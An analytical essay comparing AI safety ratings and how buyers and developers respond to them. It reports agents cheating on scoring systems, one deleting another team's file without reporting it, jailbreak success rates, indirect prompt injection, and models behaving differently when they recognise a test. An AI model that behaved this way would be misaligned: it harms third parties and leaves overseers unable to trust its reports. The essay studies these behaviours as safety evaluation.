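Most AI safety ratings count some harm to people who are not subscribers. But no rater scores the protection of non-customers separately, and none includes it in the capability rankings that help buyers choose a model. Some raters grade companies on their policies, disclosures and conduct. Others test particular models, which is closer to what Euro NCAP does with cars.

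### Report cards for companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute, a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has published the index since 2024. For the July 2026 edition, it gathered public documents and test results up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each domain, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

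| Company | Score | Overall grade | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | C- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The scores follow the American grading system, in which an A is worth 4.0 and a C is worth 2.0. The letter grades can make small changes look large. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C after the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), but its score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28. xAI's score fell much more over the same seven months, from 1.17 to 0.65.

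Five companies answered the survey, and they took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also helps a company's rating, because one indicator gives credit for it and the reviewers can reward only what they know about. Another indicator gives credit for endorsing a public statement on superintelligence from October 2025. These two indicators reward cooperation or agreement more than safety.

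The current harms domain has the most to do with identifiable victims. Four of its nine indicators are results on published tests. One is HELM Safety, a set of five tests from Stanford that covers six kinds of harm: violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, *HELM Safety*, 2024). Fraud and harassment mostly hurt people other than the user.

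The July edition added an indicator for military use, where the customer is a government and the people most at risk are not customers. The reviewers criticised Anthropic's military work, citing a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed around 120 children. The Future of Life Institute also notes that Anthropic had given up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model, and that Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know how the system had been used in such a strike.

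By a rough count, only one of the 37 indicators, user privacy, concerns customers alone. Three mainly concern non-customers: military use, watermarks that help people recognise AI-made content, and measures to stop people from removing a model's safeguards through further training. Most of the rest deal with governance, disclosure and preparation for catastrophes, which would harm customers and non-customers alike. Because each reviewer chose their own weights, nobody outside the panel can work out what share of a grade depends on harm to non-customers.

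A company can also make up for a bad record on current harms with better grades in other domains, because the index has no minimum-score rule. If the six domains count equally, as the published grades suggest, an F instead of a B- for current harms would lower Anthropic's score by about 2.7 ÷ 6 = 0.45, to roughly 2.2. Anthropic would drop behind OpenAI but stay ahead of Google DeepMind.

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* suggests that the grades are more useful for judging a supplier's governance than for choosing a product. That seems right, and it limits the effect on individual subscribers, who choose a product. But governance matters for harm that occurs before there is any product. The Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of using its models internally before it uses them widely, not afterwards. The evidence behind that advice predates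 the break-in at Hugging Face by a month.

### Scores for written promises

Twelve AI developers have published safety frameworks, documents that explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France, scores what these frameworks commit the developers to do. The latest full assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), applied 65 weighted criteria to each framework, taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It justified each of the 780 scores with quotations from the frameworks.

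Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. To find out how much of the shortfall is avoidable, Stelling and colleagues combined the best score that any developer achieved on each criterion:

| Area | Best existing practice | Median developer |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Treating risks | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing risks | 28% | 17% |
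| Overall | 51% | 18% |

A typical developer could therefore almost triple its score by copying its rivals. Developers have the most to copy in governance, perhaps because other industries have long had risk officers and internal audits. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for internal audit. Developers have less to copy in risk analysis, where even the best practice is poor.

Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reports that the top score on SaferAI's scale is for measures a company has implemented in exemplary fashion. Stelling and colleagues are more cautious about their own scores, warning that written commitments may not match what companies do and that they checked whether commitments were present rather than how good they were. A developer could therefore raise its score by adding written commitments without changing its practices.

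California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own safety framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to write "may consider" instead of "will". SaferAI's ratings give them a reason to be specific, because vague commitments score lower.

The frameworks deal with risks such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control, so nearly all the people they could protect are not customers. But because they cover only catastrophes, a company could earn full marks from SaferAI even if its image generator produced fake sexual pictures of strangers every day.

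Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index grades developers on how much they disclose. A developer that openly reports weak safeguards can score higher than one that keeps strong safeguards secret, so a high score is not evidence that people who are not its customers are safe. Disclosure does give other raters information they need. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), nobody has the standardised data needed to track fairness, privacy or explainability over time.

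### Refusing the right requests

Two companies launched ratings of models on 1 December 2026. One was Artificial Analysis, which already compared models' capability, speed and price for buyers. Its new Safety Index combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which checks whether a model's refusals hold when someone tries common ways around them (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026).

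If the index counted only refusals, a model that refused everything would come first. Artificial Analysis therefore also tests harmless requests on similar subjects, and averages the share of harmful requests refused with the share of harmless ones answered. Refusals count for more. Suppose, with invented weights, that they count for 60% and answers for 40%. A model that refuses everything scores

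0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60,

while a model that gets nine out of ten right on both sides scores 90.

This design weakens one of the main commercial objections to rating safeguards, that buyers may take a high score as a warning that the model refuses legitimate requests. Here, a developer loses points for blocking legitimate work, and a security firm like the one Hugging Face brought in might read the score for that reason alone. The score also combines, on a small scale, something customers want with something other people need. Stanford HAI notes that gains in safety can reduce accuracy and that no framework exists for handling such trade-offs, so any choice of weights is partly a guess.

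The first version covers harms that Artificial Analysis describes as almost universally condemned. These include self-harm, threats to child safety, and help with cyberattacks or chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Except for self-harm, they mostly affect people other than the user. The first version leaves other subjects for later, including non-consensual sexual imagery, disclosure of personal information, deception and bias.

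Artificial Analysis says it omitted areas where the right response depends on judgement or context. That is a good reason to postpone testing for bias. It is a weaker reason to postpone testing for non-consensual sexual imagery, which hardly anyone defends, although a model may be unable to tell whether the person in a picture has consented. The score therefore leaves out one of the best-documented harms to people who are not customers.

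Artificial Analysis worked with Nvidia and Microsoft to develop a list of risks for businesses, and it names more than 20 other supporters, including Hugging Face and the security company CrowdStrike. Some of these partners, including Nvidia, develop models that safety raters test. This is not an issuer-pays arrangement, and security companies have good reason to care about attacks. But a list of risks for businesses will tend to reflect their concerns, and the people in fake sexual images had no obvious representative among the partners.

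Artificial Analysis tests models as a motivated wrongdoer would use them. It uses proprietary models through their developers' own services, with any filters those services have, but runs open-weight models on its own machines without a separate filter. This is the right comparison for potential victims, because a criminal can download an open-weight model and run it the same way. It may be unfair to a company that offers an open-weight model behind good filters.

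### Seventeen tests and no overall grade

The other newcomer was the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that specialises in testing AI for security and safety. By early December, the tracker had published reports on 78 models. Gray Swan writes its own tests, keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them, and publishes each result separately. The 17 tests cover nine risk areas, from chemical weapons to bias.

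Some of these tests protect strangers. Two measure how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical or biological weapons. The rates were 1.4% and 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 at a success rate of 1.4% would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.986^50 ≈ 51%). Developers can reduce this risk by closing the accounts of people who keep trying, but a rate per attempt does not capture that.

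Other tests, such as those for flattery and manipulative design, protect the user. A third kind, which is harder to classify, is Gray Swan's measure of how often AI agents cheat, for instance by satisfying a scoring system without doing the job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report this. The person who gave the order got the free space, but the other team lost its file.

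The differences between models on this test are very large:

| Model or group | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

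Each model attempts 25 scenarios, with five repetitions of each variant, so the margins of error are wide. The range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. A single grade for each company would hide the gap between Google's best and worst models, which is too large for margins of that size to explain, and the gap between Anthropic's Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which is probably too large as well.

Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers those developers findings good enough to cite when they release a model. A rater in this position has a reason to avoid offending its clients, even if no client pays for a particular public score.

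Gray Swan gave an early reassuring sign when it published very poor results for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, even though it is developing 12 more tests with Nvidia. The model was the easiest to break of the 24 in Gray Swan's November competition, and it also did badly on indirect prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or document take over an agent that reads them. One partner's bad results cannot show that Gray Swan treats all its clients alike, but the agencies that rated mortgage securities in 2007 offered few such examples.

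One advantage of having no overall grade is that a government worried about biological weapons can look at the results on those and ignore the results on flattery. But a developer can also choose which results to advertise, and with 17 tests, most developers will be able to find one they do well on.

### The weakest safeguards

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes the rating that focuses most on people who are not customers. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tested how well four leading models' safeguards prevent misuse for chemical, biological and cyber attacks. It rates each model by the estimated cost to an attacker of finding a reliable way past its safeguards. In July 2026, the models from Anthropic and OpenAI withstood every attack FAR.AI tried, while those from Google and xAI did not. The estimated costs differed by more than a factor of 100.

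FAR.AI stresses that a good result does not prove that a model is safe, since it tried only some of the possible attacks. It ranks the models from least to most secure, the reverse of the usual order, because an attacker refused by one model can try another. The public's safety therefore depends heavily on the least secure model available to attackers.

This makes it harder to reward a developer for protecting strangers. If nine of ten equally capable models have excellent safeguards, a criminal can use the tenth, and the spending on the other nine achieves less than their scores suggest. Victims gain most when the tenth developer improves, but that developer may gain the least from a ranking because it could at best catch up. FAR.AI has therefore also published a minimum standard consisting only of defences that some developers already use, which it suggests governments could require when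 they buy AI.

### Do the raters agree?

Raters broadly agree that Anthropic and OpenAI are ahead of Google on safety. The next table adds SaferAI's scores from July 2025, when it gave Anthropic 35% (MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025)). It also adds letter grades for individual models from EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* (2026), which describes them as preliminary. Where a rater tested several of a developer's models, the table shows the best result.

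| Rating | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, overall | C+ | C | C |
| SaferAI, written commitments | 35% | 33% | 20% |
| EuroSafeAI | A (81) | B (76) | B (73) |
| FAR.AI, safeguards against severe misuse | Held | Held | Did not hold |
| Gray Swan, cheating (lower is better) | 4.1% | 0.8% | 8.0% |

Anthropic leads on policies and commitments, and OpenAI leads on avoiding cheating. Google's newest models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, and resistance to these attacks mainly protects the person using the agent. A buyer worried about having an agent hijacked and a buyer worried about harm to strangers could reasonably choose different developers from the same rater's results.

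The raters agree less about lower-ranked companies. xAI failed the Future of Life Institute's index, its model did not hold up in FAR.AI's tests, and its agents cheated in half of Gray Swan's runs. EuroSafeAI nevertheless gave xAI's Grok 4.20 a B, with 71 points, only ten fewer than the best model. The institute gave DeepSeek an F, but EuroSafeAI gave its V3.2 model a B, with 73 points, the same as Google's best. The two raters rank these companies in almost the same order, but the institute's F suggests that a buyer should stay away, even where EuroSafeAI's B suggests a respectable product.

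Some of the agreement may come from shared evidence. The Future of Life Institute's four indicators for safety frameworks have the same names as the four parts of SaferAI's assessment. The institute also uses tests from Stanford and from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), another nonprofit, which runs its own ranking. When several raters use the same material, a mistake in it will appear to be confirmed several times. FAR.AI and Gray Swan wrote their own tests, so their results are better evidence that the leaders are ahead.

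Much of the disagreement probably comes from raters covering different subjects, although differences in measurement mattered more among the raters that Berg and colleagues compared. It is too early to separate the two causes for AI, because few raters have measured the same model for the same harm in the same month. For example, FAR.AI and Gray Swan both tested safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, but newer models have since replaced those in FAR.AI's first results.

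### Children as users and as strangers

A few schemes focus on protecting the people who use AI. A child-safety institute launched in Denmark in 2026 is modeled on crash tests, but it resembles only the early part of Euro NCAP's work, which was protecting people inside the car. Parents will look for such a rating even if they have no concern for strangers. It covers quality that buyers can't see for themselves, which ratings handle well.

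A rating of chatbots for children can protect a girl who talks to one every evening, but it does not protect her from a classmate who uses a different product to humiliate her with a fake image. Her parents would pay for a safer chatbot, but they cannot buy safeguards in the other product, because the classmate chose it.

### A score for strangers

FAR.AI's leaderboard comes closest to a separate score for how well non-customers are protected, but it covers only attacks that could cause mass harm, which leaves out fraud and fake sexual images. Artificial Analysis publishes a single score that mostly concerns harm to others but also includes self-harm and answers to harmless requests. The Future of Life Institute considers a wider range of victims than either, but combines harm to them with whistleblowing rules and user privacy. Gray Swan has the data for a separate non-customer score but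 does not calculate one.

None of the model tests fully covers harm during a developer's own experiments, as happened at Hugging Face and in Philadelphia. To grade this, a rater would need to know what happens inside the company, and for now it would depend on surveys, investigations and what the company chooses to reveal.

A separate safety score for AI might do little good, as with Euro NCAP's separate pedestrian stars before 2009. Capability rankings are the closest AI equivalent to the overall stars that car buyers look for, and raters have so far left safety out of them.

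The Intelligence Index that Artificial Analysis (2026) updated in October gives equal weight to office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. The component closest to safety, worth 5% of the total, measures whether models avoid inventing facts, which mainly protects the user. In September, a tool on the company's home page, Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, recommended models by intelligence, speed and cost. The new Safety Index has its own leaderboard, and its scores do not affect a model's capability ranking. Artificial Analysis also plots safety against intelligence on a chart, so interested buyers can see both at once.

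Other ratings also keep capability and safety separate. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a dashboard with rankings for text, vision and risk, where the risk ranking uses an average of six tests. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* goes a little further by picking out models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. These products most need attention, but the list serves as a warning for people who study risk, and a buyer looking for the most capable model could even use it to choose one.

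Combining safety and capability scores into one total would matter most when the leading models are close in capability. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the Intelligence Index, GPT-6 Astra 57 and Gemini 4 Argon 50. Suppose safety made up a tenth of the total and capability the rest. A one-point lead in capability would then add 0.9 points, so a rival that scored 20 points higher for safety would gain 2 points and move ahead. An eight-point lead would add 7.2 points, so the leader would stay first even if its safety score were 70 points lower, unless the rating also required a minimum safety score.

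## How AI customers and developers have responded so far

The main capability rankings leave out safety, so buyers who want to reward a developer for protecting other people have to do so on their own initiative. Surveys and two public controversies from early 2026 give some idea of how many buyers would do this.

### What users say they would pay for

Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American adults who used AI assistants. Each participant chose six times between two hypothetical subscriptions, which differed in price and in three other features. Zou, who works at a company called Profound, used the choices to estimate what each feature was worth to users:

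| Feature | Value per month |
|---|---|
| No human reads the user's conversations | $11.20 |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 |
| The company does not train its model on the conversations | $2.97 |

All three features benefit the user, so the experiment did not measure whether users would pay to protect strangers. A similar experiment could easily include a feature that protects strangers, such as better safeguards against fraud, and would give a more direct estimate than evidence from coffee labels can.

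In Zou's survey, each extra dollar a month reduced the share of participants who chose a subscription by only about one percentage point. If real buyers reacted so weakly, a developer could raise its price by $1 to pay for safeguards and lose few customers, even if customers thought the safeguards worthless. But participants weren't spending their own money, and buyers probably care more about price when they are. In the same survey, more than 80% said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a subscription with better privacy.

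Trust alone does not seem to bring a company many customers. Among participants who ranked both assistants, 59% trusted Anthropic's Claude more than ChatGPT. Yet only 7% of users had Claude as their main assistant, while 58% had ChatGPT. One reason may be that few non-users know Claude's reputation. Of the people who had heard of Claude but did not use it, 41% placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. An independent rating might narrow that gap, although some users may have chosen Claude because they already trusted it.

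Pollsters find concern for the public much more easily when they question people as voters. *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute, an American advocacy group, describes a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. Asked to choose, 78% preferred mandatory safety standards for the most advanced AI and 8% preferred no regulation. The question did not mention any downside for the voter, so the answers do not show what people would give up for safer AI. But they do suggest that many people who would not choose a chatbot for its safeguards would support a law requiring those safeguards.

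### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, objecting in a statement to mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Most of the people these uses could harm are not Anthropic's customers, though an American user might also fear being watched.

According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on 28 February. Users could then choose between two similar products whose makers had publicly taken different positions on protecting people who are not their customers.

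Many users reacted at once. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) cites estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower that Claude's US downloads rose by 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday, and that its in-app subscription revenue rose by 28% and 25% on the same days. The firm also estimated that ChatGPT uninstalls rose by 295% on the Saturday. Fortune (2026) reported in March that, according to Anthropic, more than a million people a day were signing up for Claude.

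Some of these figures exaggerate the change. ChatGPT's daily US users fell by 13% on the Saturday, but they were only 2% below the previous week's level, so most of the fall was probably the usual weekend dip. Claude's percentages are large partly because it started with few users. Sensor Tower estimates that ChatGPT's US downloads fell by 5% on Sunday 1 March, whereas Digiday's *In graphic detail* cites a Similarweb estimate that they rose by almost 4%. Later that month ChatGPT returned to first place in Apple's US app store, according to 9to5Mac.

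Monthly figures are better for judging whether the change lasted. The next table gives the research firm Apptopia's estimates of each app's share of daily US chatbot users. The figures come from the April and May editions of Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), Digiday and a February report in Fortune (2026).

| Share of daily US users, 2026 | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
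| ChatGPT | 45.3% | 42% | 38.7% | 38.1% |
| Claude | 1.5% | 4% | 10% | 13.1% |
| Grok | 15.2% | 15.3% | 13.5% | – |

Claude kept its new users for at least two months and gained more. But it was already growing quickly before the dispute. It ranked 131st among free apps in Apple's US store on 30 January and was in the top 20 for most of February. If its share had kept rising by 2.5 percentage points a month, as it did between January and February, it would have reached 9% in April, which would mean the dispute added about 4 points. If Claude's early growth was accelerating anyway, the dispute added less. Lee also mentions a new feature that made switching easier by letting people bring another assistant's saved memories to Claude.

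ChatGPT's losses are even harder to blame on the Pentagon agreement. Its share fell by 3.3 points in March, the same as in February, when the agreement could have affected only the last day. In 2025 it had lost about 2 points a month, mostly to Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The loss in March was 1.3 points more than that, or about 3% of ChatGPT's users. So perhaps 0% to 3% of them left because of the agreement, at the low end of the 0% to 10% suggested by the coffee experiments.

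Even this comparison is imprecise, because the market was growing and, as Zou found, about 43% of users give different tasks to different assistants. Some of Claude's new users may therefore have added it without giving up ChatGPT, in which case OpenAI lost little money.

The controversy seems to have hurt OpenAI's image more than it helped Anthropic's. According to Digiday, Pulsar, a firm that analyses online discussion, scored how positively people talked about each company. Anthropic's score rose from 61.2 to 63.9 out of 100, while OpenAI's fell from 55.5 to 49.3. If buyers are generally quicker to punish a bad developer than to reward a good one, a rating may have more effect by exposing poor protection than by highlighting good protection.

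### Whether the refusal paid

By a rough calculation, Claude's new users may have been worth about $100 million to $390 million a year. This assumes a million sign-ups a day for a week, or 7 million people, with subscribers paying $20 a month. The low figure assumes that 6% subscribe, close to ChatGPT's share (about 50 million subscribers among 900 million weekly users, according to 9to5Mac). The high figure assumes 23%, the share of Claude users in Zou's survey who bought their own subscription. Digiday puts the contract that Anthropic gave up at $200 million.

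The sign-ups may therefore have been worth about as much as the contract, although some of these people would have joined anyway and many will have since stopped using Claude. The supply-chain designation was potentially much more expensive. MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says* reports a potential loss that even the higher estimate of new subscriptions would not cover.

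The actual loss may be smaller. Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation did not affect the vast majority of customers, because it covered only work done directly under Pentagon contracts. But Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors in its October prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

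Anthropic's annualised revenue grew during the dispute from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion a few months later, according to Particle News. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* says that 80% of the company's business comes from corporate clients, so people switching apps on their phones cannot explain most of the growth.

Companies had other reasons to choose Claude. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) links OpenAI's missed sales targets to Anthropic's gains in coding and corporate sales. In purchasing data from the payments company Ramp, cited by Digiday, 56% of organisations that paid for generative AI used Anthropic in March 2026, up from 29% a year earlier. Some may have preferred a supplier that had resisted the government, but annual figures cannot separate that motive from wanting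 a better programming tool.

Publicity made the refusal unusually easy for buyers to notice. In the same week, Anthropic dropped a firm promise to pause training of more powerful models if it could not guarantee their safety. That decision could affect far more people than the Pentagon contract, but as Digiday points out, the public responded to the visible dispute rather than the change in policy. A rater could help by drawing attention to such changes, though it would still have to compete with a dispute involving the president.

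### Grok's sexualised images

The Grok scandal shows what happened to a developer with conspicuously weak safeguards. From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked Grok to edit real photographs of women and children to undress them or put them in sexual poses. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, estimated that Grok's account publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

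Grok became more popular during the scandal. Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) reports that its US market share rose from 14% in December to 17.8% in January. The table above gives 15.2% for January, from the same research firm. The two figures are consistent if Reuters' figures cover only ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, whose shares in its report add up to about 100%. Ariel (2026), in *Another Billion Dollar Month*, estimates that Grok was downloaded 7 million times from Apple's app store in January, when it entered the store's worldwide top ten for the first time.

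The images were probably not the main reason for this growth. Grok's share among the three chatbots had already risen from 1.9% to 14% during 2025. An analyst told Reuters that promotion on X was probably the biggest cause, since X features Grok prominently in its menus and includes it in some paid subscriptions. News coverage may also have introduced Grok to people who had no interest in such images.

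Some customers did want sexual content. *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) describes a report that such content accounted for "well over half" of Grok's traffic. Much of it may involve invented characters or text and harm nobody. But a filter that protects real people may also block some of this harmless material, so safeguards could be unusually costly for xAI.

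Figures from after X restricted Grok are consistent with such a cost. X limited some of Grok's functions to paying users. Social Media Today reports that worldwide downloads of the Grok app fell from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April. Aaj News' *Elon Musk’s Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026) says the app fell from second to fifth among chatbot apps by daily users over the same months.

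This decline has several possible causes too. Charging for any feature drives away people who only wanted it for free. Claude was growing quickly, top engineers were leaving xAI, and interest that follows a scandal usually fades. Some people may also have left in disgust. But the earlier rise may have started to reverse only after the restrictions. Apptopia's *SpaceX IPO deep dive on Grok and X* found that Grok's daily use worldwide grew by 56% in the first quarter of 2026 and that the share of US users who stopped using it kept falling. If customers were leaving in protest, they were too few to show up in these figures.

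The restrictions also left many victims unprotected. In February, Reuters found that Grok's account on X had stopped producing such images, but the separate chatbot still made them on request. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that dozens of fake sexual images of celebrities and an American politician were still on Grok's website.

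Legal pressure has given xAI a clearer financial reason to act than its customers have. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in a filing for investors, according to Clubic. That is only about 0.2% of the $250 billion at which the purchase valued xAI. The risk has since grown: Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reports that in November two state attorneys general sued several of Elon Musk's companies over the images.

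### Better grades and weaker promises

Developers have had longer than customers to respond to safety ratings, since the Future of Life Institute published its first index in December 2024. These are the overall grades of five companies that have appeared in every edition:

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
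| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F |

Four of the five companies have better grades than they started with, but most of the improvement came in the first year. Some indicators and reviewers also changed between editions, so a small rise may not mean that a company became safer.

The companies with the best grades have retreated from their most demanding promises. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Anthropic kept its C+ because its grade also depends on many other things.

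Some companies justified the change by pointing to what competitors might do. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-funded rivals in several countries stop at the same time and outsiders can verify it. The condition makes commercial sense because a company that paused alone could lose a large part of its business, while the public would still face the danger from its rivals' models. A slightly better grade is a very small reward compared with that loss.

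The same four companies have also moved towards military work, which all of them used to prohibit. Relaxing that restriction can win them government contracts, and the index's criticism has not outweighed that reward.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, thinks the index is influencing companies. He told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that more than half of the companies now answer it, though hardly any were interested at first (Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). He has an interest in believing this, but his claim is plausible, since Euro NCAP's stars may also have worked partly through arguments inside carmakers.

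Companies with poor grades can also dismiss the rating. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose business customers can add their own safety controls. This is fair for customers who want those controls, but someone who leaves them out can still harm other people.

Changes that look like responses to a grade usually have another possible cause. Meta published a more detailed safety framework and rose from sixth place to fourth in July 2026. But several companies were updating their frameworks at the time, and the institute notes that legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union were approaching. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy before the first index appeared, after press reports about clauses that discouraged former employees from criticising the company. The restrictions on Grok followed a public scandal and official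 investigations.

The best evidence that developers respond to ratings concerns disclosure. Developers scored an average of 37 out of 100 on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2023. For the 2024 edition, Stanford's researchers asked developers to submit reports on themselves, and the average rose to 58. Companies disclosed new information on an average of about 17 of the 100 indicators. The researchers had asked for specific information that was relatively easy to provide, and companies supplied it within months.

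After the earlier improvement, the average fell to 40 in 2025. Some of the fall may be due to a harder test, because the researchers had revised the indicators and assessed a somewhat different group of companies.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the cost of leaving out hacking

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot took a more direct step to protect people who are not its customers by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to limit misuse. This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

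The method suits an open-weight model. Once people have downloaded the model, its developer cannot stop them from removing refusals or filters, but they would have to train it further to give it knowledge it never learned. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

The loss of hacking ability does not seem to have made the model uncompetitive. Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December the model led all open-weight models on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which compares general capability. A developer can therefore give up some dangerous ability and still offer the strongest open-weight model. The cost of protection may sometimes be small enough for a modest reward to cover it, which would meet the profit condition.

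Security firms that want to use Kimi to test their own defences now get a weaker model, and some may choose a competitor. A company analysing an attack, as Hugging Face had to in July, might also find Kimi less helpful. Moonshot also had to find and remove the material. A capability index does not measure these effects or show how many customers Moonshot gained or lost.

Potential victims gained only limited protection. The model scored 81% on the hacking test instead of 90.5%, so it failed twice as often, but its predecessor had scored only 33%. Removing enough material to bring the score down to the predecessor's level might have damaged the ordinary programming ability that many customers pay for, so the cost of this first step is a poor guide to the cost of thorough protection.

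No rating is known to have prompted Moonshot's decision. The Progress Index gave the company no credit for it. The model would have ranked at least as high if Moonshot had left the material in and the model had performed equally well on everything else.

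## Does the car model carry over to AI?

Capability rankings could have rewarded Moonshot for removing the hacking material if they had counted the protection of non-customers, as Euro NCAP's star ratings count the protection of pedestrians. An AI rater could easily copy Euro NCAP's arithmetic, but AI models differ from cars in ways that could make the ratings less accurate or leave non-customers in as much danger as before.

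### Tests that a model may recognise

A laboratory can launch the same artificial head at the same spot on two cars of one model and expect nearly the same reading. But AI developers often change a model, its filters or the software around it after release. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding come with the conditions under which it holds and expire when those conditions change, with automated checks between full assessments. This seems workable because a rater can send a model hundreds of thousands of prompts without damaging it.

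Test recognition is harder to deal with. A bonnet bends the same way whether a real or artificial head hits it, but an AI model may behave differently if it infers that it is being tested.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, by two OpenAI researchers, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), compares how six models behaved as agents in safety tests and in comparable real use. It looks at what an agent does when it meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six models did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for models that most often misstated what the test was for. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its success rate substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects.

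A ranking would still be right if every model did worse in tests than in real use by the same amount, but it can be wrong if the gap varies between models. Suppose, with invented figures, that model A acts safely in 92% of real cases and 80% of test cases, and model B in 88% and 86%. The rating would place B above A, although A is safer in use.

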